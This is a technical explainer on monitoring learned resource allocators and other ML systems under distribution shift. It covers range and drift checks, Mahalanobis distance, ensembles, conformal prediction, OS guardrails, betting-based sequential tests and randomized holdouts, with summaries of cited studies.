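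A model can also make a wrong prediction from an input that looks familiar. If an app update makes phones refresh on the hour, the load curve looks normal up to 9:55, but the forecast for 10:00 is wrong. A model can also fail to learn some cases within the range of its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a traffic sign that a model never learned because engineers tuned its settings for the best overall score. A check for new inputs could treat such a sign as familiar.

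### Range and drift checks

The simplest monitor compares each input with its range in the training data. This catches broken sensors and mismatched units. For example, if software expects Celsius but receives Fahrenheit, a mild 20 °C is read as 68 °C, which is hotter than any real weather.

Range checks treat each input separately, so they miss unusual combinations. Idle processors and exhausted memory bandwidth are each ordinary, but the training data may contain no machine with both. Checking more inputs also causes more false alarms. If an allocator has 100 inputs and each leaves its normal range 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is out of range 63% of the time.

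A drift check compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data, for example by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between them. It can detect a change in the mix of inputs even when each value is normal on its own. With no shift, the distance between a batch of 100 independent readings and a very large training set will exceed 0.136 about 5% of the time. With 10,000 readings, the distance exceeded 5% of the time falls to 0.0136. A check on a small batch can therefore miss moderate shifts, while a large batch takes longer to collect and can trigger alarms about differences too small to matter.

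These figures assume that the readings are independent, but a service's load at 9:01 is usually close to its load at 9:00. A drift check that ignores this correlation would raise too many alarms. It would also raise one every night if it compared night-time load with a whole year of data, so it has to compare night-time load with load from other nights.

### Distance from the training data

Novelty detection considers all the inputs together. A simple version measures how far a new input x lies from the average training input μ. Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, allows for how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

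d(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. If processor use and memory traffic usually rise together, a server with idle processors and heavy memory traffic gets a larger distance than one where both are high.

Measuring an input's distance from the training average assumes that unfamiliar inputs lie far from that average. Suppose a service receives 20,000 requests a second at night and 100,000 by day, and rarely anything in between. A steady load of 60,000 would be close to the average, so it would seem familiar even though the training data contains almost no examples of it. A one-class support vector machine can avoid this mistake because it learns a boundary around the regions that contain most of the training data.

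Many detectors measure distance in a neural network's internal features instead of its raw inputs, but those features retain mainly information that helped with the original task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. This method scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped.

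In larger models, keeping only the features that best revealed one kind of new image raised scores by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those features worked worse on other kinds. An operator who doesn't know what will change can't choose the right features in advance. The same problem could affect a load forecaster, since a shift may first show up in details that its training discarded.

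### Ensembles and Bayesian models

Another approach is to train several copies of a model that differ only in their random starting weights. The copies learn to give similar answers where training data are plentiful, but their answers can differ where data are scarce. Disagreement therefore suggests that the answer depends on the starting weights. The method assumes that the copies will make different mistakes. Decision trees break that assumption at high loads, where their predictions all level off together.

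A Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. To make a prediction, the software draws a set of weights at random, runs the network, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results is used as the measure of uncertainty. A faster version calculates a mean and variance in a single pass but needs more memory. In both versions, the spread covers only the possibilities allowed by the network's design and the distribution assumed for the weights before training. If those possibilities all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, the spread can be small.

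Some uncertainty comes from randomness that more data would not remove. For a group of models, or repeated draws from a Bayesian one, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' means

A total variance of 400 could mean that every model forecasts 100 with a standard deviation of 20, or that half the models forecast 80 and half forecast 120, each with near certainty. In the first case, every model predicts volatile demand, and a fallback would face the same volatility. In the second, the models disagree because the data are insufficient to determine the right forecast, which is a better reason to switch to the fallback.

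Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, applies this distinction to a simulated local electricity grid. A reinforcement-learning policy sets generators, batteries and voltage equipment, and a monitor compares several estimates of the value of its action. When the estimates disagree too much, a slower optimisation program takes over. Randomness in prices, load and renewable output counts as risk and does not trigger this switch. Zhang measures the disagreement between whole distributions of outcomes, which is more general than the variance formula.

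Li and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty is the wrong test for unfamiliar inputs, even with ensembles or Bayesian methods. A model can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous input, and a classifier trained only on cars and trucks can confidently label a dog as a truck. But an operator mostly needs to know whether a prediction is bad, and uncertainty can help with that, although confident errors are a problem for both uses.

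### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around its next prediction. It needs a calibration set, made up of examples that played no part in training. Suppose an operator has 99 such examples and wants an interval that contains the true value 90% of the time. The procedure is:

1. Calculate the absolute error of each calibration forecast, |y − ŷ|.
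2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, q.
3. Report each new forecast as ŷ ± q.

If q is 6,000 requests a second, a forecast of 100,000 becomes an interval from 94,000 to 106,000. The proof adds the new forecast's error to the 99 old ones, making 100. If nothing distinguishes the new error from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest.

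This argument works for any model and any distribution of errors, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the 100 errors would be just as likely in any other order. A shift violates that condition because the newest error comes from different circumstances. If errors are normally distributed and a shift doubles their spread, the 90% interval contains the true value only 59% of the time. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so the intervals could contain the true value on every ordinary day, miss it on every public holiday, and still reach 90% overall.

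In the basic form of conformal prediction, every interval has the same width, so the width doesn't indicate which predictions are doubtful. Weighted versions give more influence to calibration examples that resemble the new input. One common weight is e^(−distance/τ), where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the nearest examples. If the new input is far from every calibration example and the software rescales their weights to add up to 1, the interval still reflects the errors of the nearest examples, which may be small. Giving the new input a weight of its own prevents this, because the interval becomes infinitely wide when no calibration example is close.

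### The Pensieve switching experiment

In 2020 Rotman and colleagues compared three early-warning signals in what was, to their knowledge, the first such study for sequences of decisions. The learned policy was Pensieve, which chooses video quality, and the fallback was the simple buffer rule. They used six sets of connection speeds, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four drawn at random from standard probability distributions. They trained Pensieve separately on each set and tested each version on all six, which gave six matched pairs of training and test sets and 30 mismatched ones. An emulator played the video in 240 chunks of about four seconds. The score rose with bitrate and fell with freezing and changes in quality.

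Pensieve beat the buffer rule in matched tests but usually lost to it in mismatched ones, where it sometimes did worse than a program that chose the quality at random. The researchers then added a monitor based on one of three signals:

| Signal | Method | Training time | Time per decision | Result over the 30 mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states | One-class support vector machine applied to recent connection speeds | Under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms | Best worst case and best average |
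| Disagreement over actions | Five separately trained policies | About 8 hours per policy | 3 ms | Average below random choice |
| Disagreement over values | Five estimates of one policy's future reward | About 4 hours per estimate | 4 ms | Highest maximum |

The state monitor switched after three unfamiliar readings in a row. Each ensemble monitor discarded the two most extreme of its five outputs and measured how much the other three disagreed. It switched when the variance of that disagreement over the last five steps stayed above a threshold for long enough. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the ensemble thresholds so that all three monitored versions scored the same in matched conditions.

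All three signals improved on plain Pensieve's worst, average and median scores in the mismatched tests. Disagreement over actions was clearly the weakest. Rotman and colleagues suggest this is because separately trained policies can learn different but equally good strategies. For example, one might build up a large buffer before raising the quality, while another raises it early and reacts quickly to trouble. Such policies would disagree even in familiar conditions, so the threshold needed to prevent constant switching there was so high that the monitor missed real problems. The value estimates all concerned the same policy, so they had a single correct answer to converge on.

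In every test where conditions matched those in training, the monitored versions scored above the buffer rule but below Pensieve alone, because they sometimes switched to the rule unnecessarily. The added computing time was a smaller drawback, since the player makes a decision only every few seconds.

The experiment tested one policy in one emulator, using mostly synthetic connection speeds, so its ranking of signals may not hold elsewhere. Disagreement over values is still used as a signal, and Zhang's 2026 monitor for electricity grids uses a more elaborate version of it.

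### Three computing tasks and three monitors

Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues built monitors for three tasks with very different time limits (*When Machine Learning Isn't Sure*, 2026).

| Task | Time for a decision | Preferred monitor | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning new servers | Seconds to minutes | Bayesian neural network | Simulation or human judgement |
| Dividing processors among services | Milliseconds | Conformal prediction | Rule based on processor utilisation |
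| Routing storage requests | Microseconds | Distance from training data | Send the request to both drives |

The server-planning task used the same Google data as the earlier test of memory-bandwidth forecasts. Engineers want to know how much memory bandwidth a planned server will need, but simulating it takes hours. On familiar platforms, the Bayesian network was slightly less accurate than the other models, with an error of 8.7%, but it also reported its uncertainty, which averaged 1.2 gigabytes a second. On the unfamiliar platform, its error rose to 47.7% and its uncertainty to 15.6 gigabytes a second. The software ran repeated passes until the spread of its predictions settled. Each pass took 0.6 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, and the whole process took less than a minute.

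Gohil and colleagues also trained the network on only two platforms. Its average uncertainty was 1.9 and 3.4 on two new platforms where it remained fairly accurate, and 15.0 on the one where it failed. A threshold between 3.4 and 15.0 would have separated the failure from the other two. These are averages for whole platforms, and only one platform caused a large failure, so they don't show how well the monitor would detect individual bad predictions.

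For the processor task, the researchers tested Sinan, a learned manager that adjusts the processors assigned to a social-network application every second. Sinan was trained on loads of 50 to 150 users. Within that range, almost no requests missed their response-time target. At 200 users, 5% missed it, and at 450 users, more than 22% did. With more users, each timeline request returned more posts and took longer, so the relationship between processors and delay changed along with the load.

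The conformal monitor compared each new input with 3,850 calibration examples and switched to the fallback when the uncertainty exceeded 15% of the predicted delay, or about five milliseconds. The fallback raised the processor allocation by 10% when utilisation passed 60% and by 30% when it passed 70%, and reduced it when utilisation was low. Both ran alongside Sinan, so a safe decision was ready without extra delay. Conformal prediction cut violations by 2–11% with similar processor use. Replacing Sinan's model with a Bayesian network cut them by 4–16%, but this version used 760 megabytes of memory and broke the task's requirement to keep the existing model. A more cautious utilisation rule had the fewest violations but used up to three times as many processors.

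The Bayesian network and conformal prediction were both too slow for the storage task. In this task, the learned component, Heimdall, predicts whether a solid-state drive will answer a request quickly and sends the request to a second drive if not. A request takes about 100 microseconds, but the Bayesian network needed 238 microseconds per check, and conformal prediction needed about 500 with 1,000 calibration examples. Conformal prediction was faster with only 100 examples, but it flagged 99.84% of requests as uncertain. Measuring the distance to the training average took 7 microseconds.

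When a request was too far from that average, the system sent it to both drives and used the first answer. With Mahalanobis distance, it flagged 17.25% of requests and cut average delay by 18% and the 99.9th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 0.1% of requests exceed, by 57%. With plain Euclidean distance, it flagged only 5.22% of requests and cut these delays by 12% and 56%, so Gohil and colleagues prefer Euclidean distance. The large effect on the slowest requests shows that the flagged requests included many slow ones. That may be partly because unusual requests, such as very large ones, tend to be slow whether or not Heimdall's prediction is right. If so, the monitor was detecting slow requests as well as unreliable predictions.

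No method was best in every case because each had a different practical weakness. Bayesian networks were slow and required a new model. Conformal prediction needed 10–20% of the data for calibration. Distance was fast, but an engineer can interpret an uncertainty of five milliseconds more easily than a distance of 12. Conformal guarantees don't depend on the shape of the data distribution, but they fail when the distribution changes after calibration, so Gohil and colleagues' description of them as independent of the distribution is true only of its shape.

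Monitors can also work in layers. Zarkos, Stojkovic and colleagues, in *The Case for Uncertainty-Governed Predictor Hierarchies in ML for Systems*, trained a small decision tree to imitate the Bayesian network from the processor task. The tree takes 0.27 milliseconds per decision, compared with 31 for the network. If the tree is uncertain, the system uses the network, and if the network is uncertain too, it uses the utilisation rule. The tree made 87–96% of decisions, with the lowest share under the heaviest load. At 87%, the expected time per decision was 4.27 milliseconds. Violations stayed within 0.5% of those with the network alone, and processor use was at most 5% higher. The tree with only the utilisation rule as a fallback did worse on both measures, so most of the reliability came from the network.

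### Safety margins for processor deadlines

A monitor's output can also adjust the allocation itself, with no switch to a fallback. Eisenklam, Montenegro and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Resource Allocation for Multi-Path Programs with In-Kernel Predictions*, present MPORA, which divides cache memory and memory bandwidth among the cores of a processor every 10 milliseconds. Each job has a deadline. For every possible allocation, small tree-based models predict how fast the job will progress and how much time it still needs. MPORA then looks for an allocation that satisfies

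predicted time remaining + q + r ≤ time until the deadline

where q is a conformal margin and r allows for errors in projecting the job's progress. A less reliable prediction therefore gets a larger margin, and the job may get more resources.

The programs themselves don't change, but their inputs do. MPORA assumes that engineers can group the inputs into operating scenarios, such as different video frame rates, and it stores a separate margin for each. To calculate the margin, it gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the scenario. The theory behind these weights shows how shift affects the guarantee:

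coverage ≥ 1 − δ − Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ

The interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ − Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ. This probability is called coverage, and δ is the error rate the operator accepts. The weight of calibration example j is wⱼ, and dⱼ measures how much the distribution of errors would change if that example swapped places with the new case. With no shift, a swap doesn't change the distribution, so every dⱼ is zero. If δ is 0.1 and the sum is 0.2, the guaranteed coverage is 70%. The formula shows why coverage can fall under shift, but an operator can't use it to predict the size of the loss, because they can't calculate the sum for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

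Eisenklam and colleagues tested six standard programs in four scenarios each, with a target of 90% coverage, meaning that prediction errors should stay within the margin 90% of the time. For predictions of progress over the next 10 milliseconds, coverage ranged from 83% to 99%. For predictions of remaining time, which matter most for deadlines, it ranged from 68% to 100% and fell short of the target in 11 of the 24 cases. At 68%, errors exceed the margin more than three times as often as intended. Two of the three worst results came from the scenario with the longest-running inputs. The researchers suspect that a few extremely long runs made the calibration data unrepresentative and suggest collecting more such runs or adding another scenario. A scenario that nobody anticipated would have no suitable margin.

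On a four-core system, MPORA met all deadlines for three times as many task sets as DNA, an earlier allocator, while using 0.29% of processing time on average. DNA assumes that every job follows the worst-case path through its program, whereas MPORA adapts to the job's input. The test doesn't separate the benefit of that adaptation from that of the conformal margins.

### Choosing a threshold

Every monitor that switches needs a threshold, and the best one depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a false alarm costs 5, because the fallback is less efficient, and a missed failure costs 95. Suppose also that the fallback prevents the whole loss if the failure is real. If p is the probability that the learned allocator is about to fail, staying with it has an expected cost of 95p, and switching has an expected cost of 5(1 − p). Switching is cheaper when

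p > 5 / (5 + 95) = 5%

With these costs, an operator should accept that most switches will turn out to be unnecessary.

The operator has to estimate how often each distance or level of disagreement precedes a failure, because neither measure is a probability. That frequency depends on how common failures are. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of failures and goes off in 1% of sound decisions. If one decision in 1,000 is a failure, an alarm means an 8% chance of failure. Switching to the fallback is then worthwhile, although about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. If failures are ten times rarer, an alarm means only a 0.9% chance of failure, and the operator should ignore it. A shift can suddenly make failures more common, so that the same alarm becomes worth acting on.

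Several of the monitors for computing tasks avoid this estimate by flagging any input whose distance exceeds the 90th percentile of distances in the training data. This threshold is easy to set, but it necessarily flags about 10% of familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends writing the requirement as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, which makes the trade-off explicit. Zhang's method for the electricity grid likewise takes a tolerance for missed detections as an input.

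Frequent checks turn a low false-alarm rate into many false alarms. A monitor that checks every second makes 86,400 checks a day, so a rate of 0.1% produces about 86 false alarms. These are rarely independent, because the unusual reading that causes one often lasts into the next second. This makes it less effective to require three alarms in a row before switching to the fallback. With independent errors, that rule would allow about one unnecessary switch every 32 years. If each false alarm instead has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the 86 alarms come in about 43 bursts, a quarter of which contain at least three alarms, so the system makes about 11 unnecessary switches a day.

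Waiting for three alarms in a row also delays the response to real failures. If each check independently has an 80% chance of detecting a continuing failure, a single alarm takes 1.25 checks on average and three in a row take 4.8. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a forecast that covers half an hour, but a storage drive could handle many thousands of requests in those seconds.

Waiting makes the most sense when the learned policy can cope with short disturbances. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that recent robot policies often can, so its monitor checks for consecutive unfamiliar observations and combines them with uncertainty about the robot's next action. It estimates that uncertainty from the range of actions a single policy proposes. This avoids comparing separately trained policies, which can disagree because they learned different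 good strategies.

How a monitor combines its signals also affects the balance between missed failures and false alarms. *AI-Driven, Timing-Aware Power Optimization* (2026) describes a tool for reducing chip power use that switches to a fixed procedure if its ensemble disagrees, an input leaves the calibrated range or a calibration test fails. Suppose three such checks each detect 80% of failures and raise false alarms 1% of the time, all independently. If any one check can trigger the switch, the monitor detects 99% of failures, but false alarms triple to about 3%. Requiring all three almost eliminates false alarms but detects only 51% of failures. In practice, the checks often miss the same failures, so letting any one trigger the switch is likely to catch fewer than 99%. For example, if an app update changes what follows a familiar load curve, the input stays within range and the ensemble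 may still agree.

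## Detecting harm from outcomes

Checks on inputs and predictions can miss a shift, such as the app update that makes phones refresh on the hour. A monitor that measures response times would detect the shortage of servers within seconds, whatever its cause. But such an outcome monitor can raise an alarm only after the harm has begun.

Outcomes also help distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) applied an income model trained on California census data to other places. The inputs in Washington, DC and in South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, so a threshold on the size of the input shift would have treated the two places alike. However, the model's error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

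### What to measure

Delay is the obvious measure for an online service, but the average can hide very slow requests. If 98% of requests take 50 milliseconds and 2% take two seconds, the average is only 89 milliseconds, so operators usually track a high percentile as well. Delay also covers only the requests that the service answered, so to measure unmet demand, operators have to count the requests that the service refused or users abandoned. Other monitors detect broken constraints, such as a job that exceeds its memory limit or a hospital ward with more patients than its staffing rules allow.

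Totals can also conceal harm to a small group. Suppose users in one region send 5% of requests, and their failure rate rises from 1% to 10% while everyone else's stays at 1%. The overall failure rate rises only to 1.45%. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, warns that overall figures often miss such failures unless the monitor also checks subgroups. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, found that tools for monitoring performance and drift were more mature than tools for monitoring responsible use, which includes fairness. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes testing individual reports of harm as they arrive to identify groups that are harmed disproportionately. This would work less well for people who rarely complain.

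None of these measures shows whether another policy would have done better. Delay may rise because demand has risen, and the fallback might then do even worse.

### Late and missing outcomes

An autoscaler's operator learns about slow responses in seconds, while the main outcome in the Dutch placement study took two years to observe. Even when the wait is short, the worst outcomes may arrive last, because a request that takes 30 seconds has no response time to record until it finishes. Suppose a service has received 1,000 requests and answered 950, ten of them late. Among the answered requests, 1.1% were late, but if the 50 still pending all turn out late, the rate for all 1,000 is 6%.

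This matters for monitors with a false-alarm guarantee. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that its guarantee still holds when outcomes arrive late, as long as the delays are unrelated to the outcomes. Slow requests break that condition. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) doesn't need the condition because it allows for the largest effect that pending outcomes could have, much as the 6% does here. This widens the range of uncertainty while many outcomes are pending.

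Some decision-makers learn the outcome only for people they accept. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans, admissions and healthcare as examples. Suppose a training programme starts to receive applicants from a new industry and rejects them all because its model wrongly gives them low scores. The completion rate among accepted applicants stays at 90%, so a monitor that tracks this rate reports no problem. Such a monitor can detect places given to the wrong people, but it can't detect places wrongly refused unless the programme accepts a few low-scoring applicants at random.

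Where waiting for harm to occur is dangerous, a monitor can predict it instead. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) simulated a cart that balances a pole. When they changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, the motion in many settings looked very unlike the training data, yet the pole stayed up. They therefore built a monitor for vehicles that predicts collisions and does not raise an alarm just because conditions are unfamiliar.

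The monitor puts an interval around each prediction and adjusts its width as outcomes arrive. A miss is an outcome that falls outside the interval. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the miss rate used to set the next interval by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the interval, and each hit raises the rate by 0.5 points. Over 1,000 predictions, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within 1.9 points of 10%, however conditions change. The misses can still cluster, so the guarantee offers little protection in the first minutes after a shift.

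When outcomes take years to observe, an operator can use a simulation to look for a classifier's weak points. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) models how the variables in a dataset affect one another, then weakens or strengthens one relationship in steps until the classifier's performance falls below a chosen limit. Engineers can then see which relationships to watch, but only for the changes they thought to simulate.

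### Guardrails for an operating system

*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes guardrails for learned policies in the kernel, the operating system's core, which divides processor time, memory and storage among programs. Each guardrail pairs a property that should hold with an action to take when it doesn't.

| What it concerns | Property | Example |
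|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Inputs resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of each input match those in training |
| Outputs | Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | Noisy measurements don't make a congestion controller's sending rate jump |
| Outputs | Decisions are legal | The model allocates no more memory than is available |
| Behaviour | Decisions are good enough | A learned cache rule beats discarding items at random |
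| Behaviour | The model is worth its running cost | The time it saves exceeds the time it takes to run |
| Behaviour | The system stays fair and keeps working | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

The checks on behaviour need no access to the model and would work equally well on a hand-written policy. Unlike checks in the earlier SOL framework, a guardrail doesn't have to belong to one learned component, so it can cover a delay that several components affect together.

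Four actions are possible. *Report* logs the inputs and the system's state for engineers to study, which suits early warnings such as input drift. *Replace* switches to a known safe policy. *Retrain* starts training offline on newer data. This doesn't improve decisions made in the meantime, and it needs protection against malicious programs that could trigger it repeatedly. *Deprioritize* lowers a task's priority or ends it to free resources for others. Saxena and colleagues consider this drastic and would reserve it for cases where falling back isn't feasible.

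### The LinnOS test

Saxena and colleagues demonstrate one guardrail on LinnOS, which, like Heimdall, redirects a storage request to a second drive if it predicts that the first will be slow. The serious mistake is a false submit, in which the model predicts a fast response but the request goes to a slow drive. The guardrail checked the false-submit rate every second and, when it exceeded 5%, disabled the model and returned the system to its default behaviour. In a plot of the results, the moving average of response times falls after the switch, to below that of LinnOS without a guardrail.

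This test shows that disabling the model helped once. Saxena and colleagues don't report how often the guardrail would disable the model unnecessarily or miss a failure, and they didn't vary the 5% limit. They also didn't plot the default behaviour from the start, so the test can't show whether the model was worth using before the switch. The test covers one property and one action, and the system never switched back to the model.

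A 5% limit can miss a useless model or disable a sound one. If the rate is a share of all requests and only 4% of requests would meet a slow drive, a useless model that always predicts a fast answer would never exceed the limit. If the true rate is an acceptable 4% and each check covers 100 new requests, the measured rate would exceed 5% by chance in about one check in five, so the guardrail would probably disable a sound model within seconds.

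### Guardrails that trigger one another

Saxena and colleagues warn that several guardrails can form a feedback loop in which correcting one violation causes another. Suppose a learned autoscaler runs 100 servers with a delay of 250 milliseconds, while the fallback runs 130 servers with a delay of 150 milliseconds. One guardrail switches to the fallback when the delay exceeds 200 milliseconds. Another switches back to the learned autoscaler when the service uses more than 120 servers. The service alternates between the two for as long as these conditions last.

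Each guardrail would pass if tested alone. Slower switching would reduce the number of changes but wouldn't solve the problem, because neither policy satisfies both limits. Someone has to decide in advance which limit can be violated, or provide a third option such as refusing some requests. Saxena and colleagues leave the problem for future work.

### Checking the same allocator repeatedly

An ordinary statistical test controls the chance of a false alarm for a single check. If an operator runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every day, there is a 79% chance that a sound allocator will trigger at least one false alarm within 30 days. If each day's test instead pools all the data so far, that chance grows more slowly but doesn't stop growing.

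Checking a statistical bound repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this on simulated data, using an ordinary lower bound on an average that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong at that rate when they checked it once, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. An operator can compensate by making each check stricter, for example by giving check number i a false-alarm rate of 6δ/(π²i²), so that the rates add up to δ over unlimited checks. With δ at 10%, however, the thirtieth check is allowed a false-alarm rate of only 0.007%. This correction does not account for successive checks sharing most of their data, so it is stricter than necessary and detects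 real harm later.

Betting offers a better method. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, treat monitoring as a gamble against the claim that the allocator is sound. Let zᵢ be 1 if response i is late and 0 if it is on time, let ε be the acceptable rate of late responses, and let λ be the size of the bet. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and after t responses has

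M = (1 + λ(z₁ − ε)) · (1 + λ(z₂ − ε)) · … · (1 + λ(zₜ − ε))

With ε at 5% and λ at 1, a late response multiplies the money by 1.95 and an on-time one multiplies it by 0.95. If 5% of responses are late, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would make money on average. The operator can check the money after every response and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

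The money reaches $20 after about 35 responses on average if the rate of late responses rises to 20%, and after roughly 150 if it rises only to 10%. Timans and colleagues adjust the size of the bet based on past results, which helps because small bets work better for small increases.

The guarantee holds only if the chance of a late response is at most 5%, no matter what has just happened. Late responses tend to come in bursts, so a service with an acceptable average can still break this condition and cause false alarms. Testing only a sample of requests, spaced well apart, would help but would slow detection.

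A long sound period also slows the alarm, because the gambler loses most of the money before the trouble starts. Cao uses a standard remedy, which is to top the money up to $1 before each bet if it has fallen below that. Topping up weakens the guarantee, so the alarm level has to be much higher. With an alarm at $100,000, a sound allocator runs for at least 100,000 responses on average before a false alarm. If the share of late responses rises to 20%, the alarm then takes roughly 130 responses to detect it, and a rise to 10% takes roughly 550.

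### Tolerated harm and detectable drift

With enough data, a test for any change will eventually find one. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead ask whether a model's error has risen by more than an amount the operator tolerates. Their monitor raises an alarm when

L > U + ε_tol

Here U is an upper bound on the error before deployment, ε_tol is the tolerated increase, and L is a lower bound on the error in use that holds at every time with high probability. One way to compute L is to bet against every possible error rate at once and take the lowest rate that the bets haven't ruled out. In one simulation, 1,000 test examples put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With that margin, a measured error of 4% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would need strong evidence that the error in use exceeds 11.5%.

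One test of the method used a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Blurring the images or drawing zigzags over them changed the inputs visibly but didn't consistently raise an alarm. Shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised one, although to a person this looks like the mildest of the changes. A comparison test for any departure from the original data used a score that reflected the model's mistakes. It behaved similarly under slow harmless and slow harmful drift.

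If conditions may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas's method tracks the average error rate since deployment, which can dilute recent harm. Suppose the error rate is 5% for the first 900 decisions and 20% after that. The average doesn't pass 10% until the allocator has made more than 450 further decisions, about 90 of them wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe how to start a new test at every step, which avoids the dilution but limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever raising one.

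Lending gives another reason to choose carefully which harm to measure. In a recession more borrowers default, but a lender with a fixed budget may still be lending to the right people. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents a monitor that takes each month's total number of defaults as given and tests whether the model's scores still separate risky loans from safe ones. By design, it does not detect a uniform rise in defaults, so a lender that also decides how much to lend would need a second monitor for the overall default rate.

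### Monitoring with few true outcomes

Finding out whether a decision was right may require an expert's review, and an operator can afford only some of these. One approach is to let another model judge the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine one true label with 15 model-generated labels at each step. In its simplest form, the estimate is

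error according to the generated labels + (true error − error according to generated labels, on the checked cases)

The part in brackets corrects the judging model's bias, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if that model is poor. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, a monitor using only true labels raised one at step 800, and a monitor with no true labels never raised one. Cutting the delay from 200 steps to about 160 is useful but modest, and the test allowed a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library that runs such monitors on batches, such as a week's traffic. Its guarantee is approximate and needs enough human labels in every batch.

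An operator can also choose when to check outcomes. If reviewers check one decision in every 100, a failure that starts just after a check goes unexamined for 99 decisions. Cao's method starts intensive checking when the inputs change, but raises an alarm only if the outcomes are bad. In simulations, it took about 1,300 decisions to detect harm even as the checking budget shrank, while the fastest method that ignored the inputs slowed from 4,692 decisions to 20,601.

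The approach has two weaknesses. In DC, where the shift was harmless, the trigger requested more than 99% of labels. When Cao made the model worse without changing the inputs, a version with a 0.2% budget failed to detect the harm within 200,000 decisions in all 500 runs. Adding scheduled checks that didn't depend on the inputs reduced the failures to 49.

### Comparison with a randomized holdout

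An alarm about outcomes doesn't identify their cause. Slow responses could come from the allocator, a surge in demand or a failing network. An operator can isolate the allocator's effect by letting the fallback govern a small random share of users, called a holdout. Both groups face the same demand and network conditions, so a lasting difference between them measures the effect of using the allocator instead of the fallback. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes holdouts in healthcare, where some patients receive standard care whatever the model predicts. Their outcomes can also serve as training data that the model hasn't influenced, although holdouts are difficult to implement, according to the paper.

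The holdout gives up part of the learned allocator's benefit. If the allocator saves 10,000 servers, a 5% holdout reduces that saving by about 500, and in a public service it may mean knowingly giving some people the worse policy. A small holdout also produces a noisy estimate. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 requests go to the fallback and about 1% are late under either policy. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.28 percentage points, even if requests are independent. The comparison would reveal a doubling of late responses but not a rise from 1% to 1.2%. Detecting rare harms takes far more data, as was the case for frozen video in the Puffer trial.

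Late outcomes complicate the comparison because a policy can affect when results arrive. An allocator that serves short jobs first completes more jobs by noon, even if it completes no more by evening. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, estimate how much each policy would have achieved so far if it had applied to everyone. An analyst can check the result at any time without raising the false alarm rate. The method doesn't forecast pending outcomes, so a lead at noon doesn't show which policy will finish ahead.

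Lindon and Kallus assume that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group's outcomes. Allocators often violate this assumption because both groups draw on the same resource. Suppose a pool can serve 1,000 requests and receives 1,100, of which 1,045 are under the learned policy and 55 are in a holdout under the fallback. The learned policy claims capacity sooner and gets 965 requests served, leaving room for only 35 from the holdout. Its success rate is 92.3%, compared with 63.6% for the fallback. But the pool would serve 1,000 requests if all 1,100 were under the same policy, whichever policy that was. The 28.7-point difference comes entirely from the learned policy taking capacity from the holdout.

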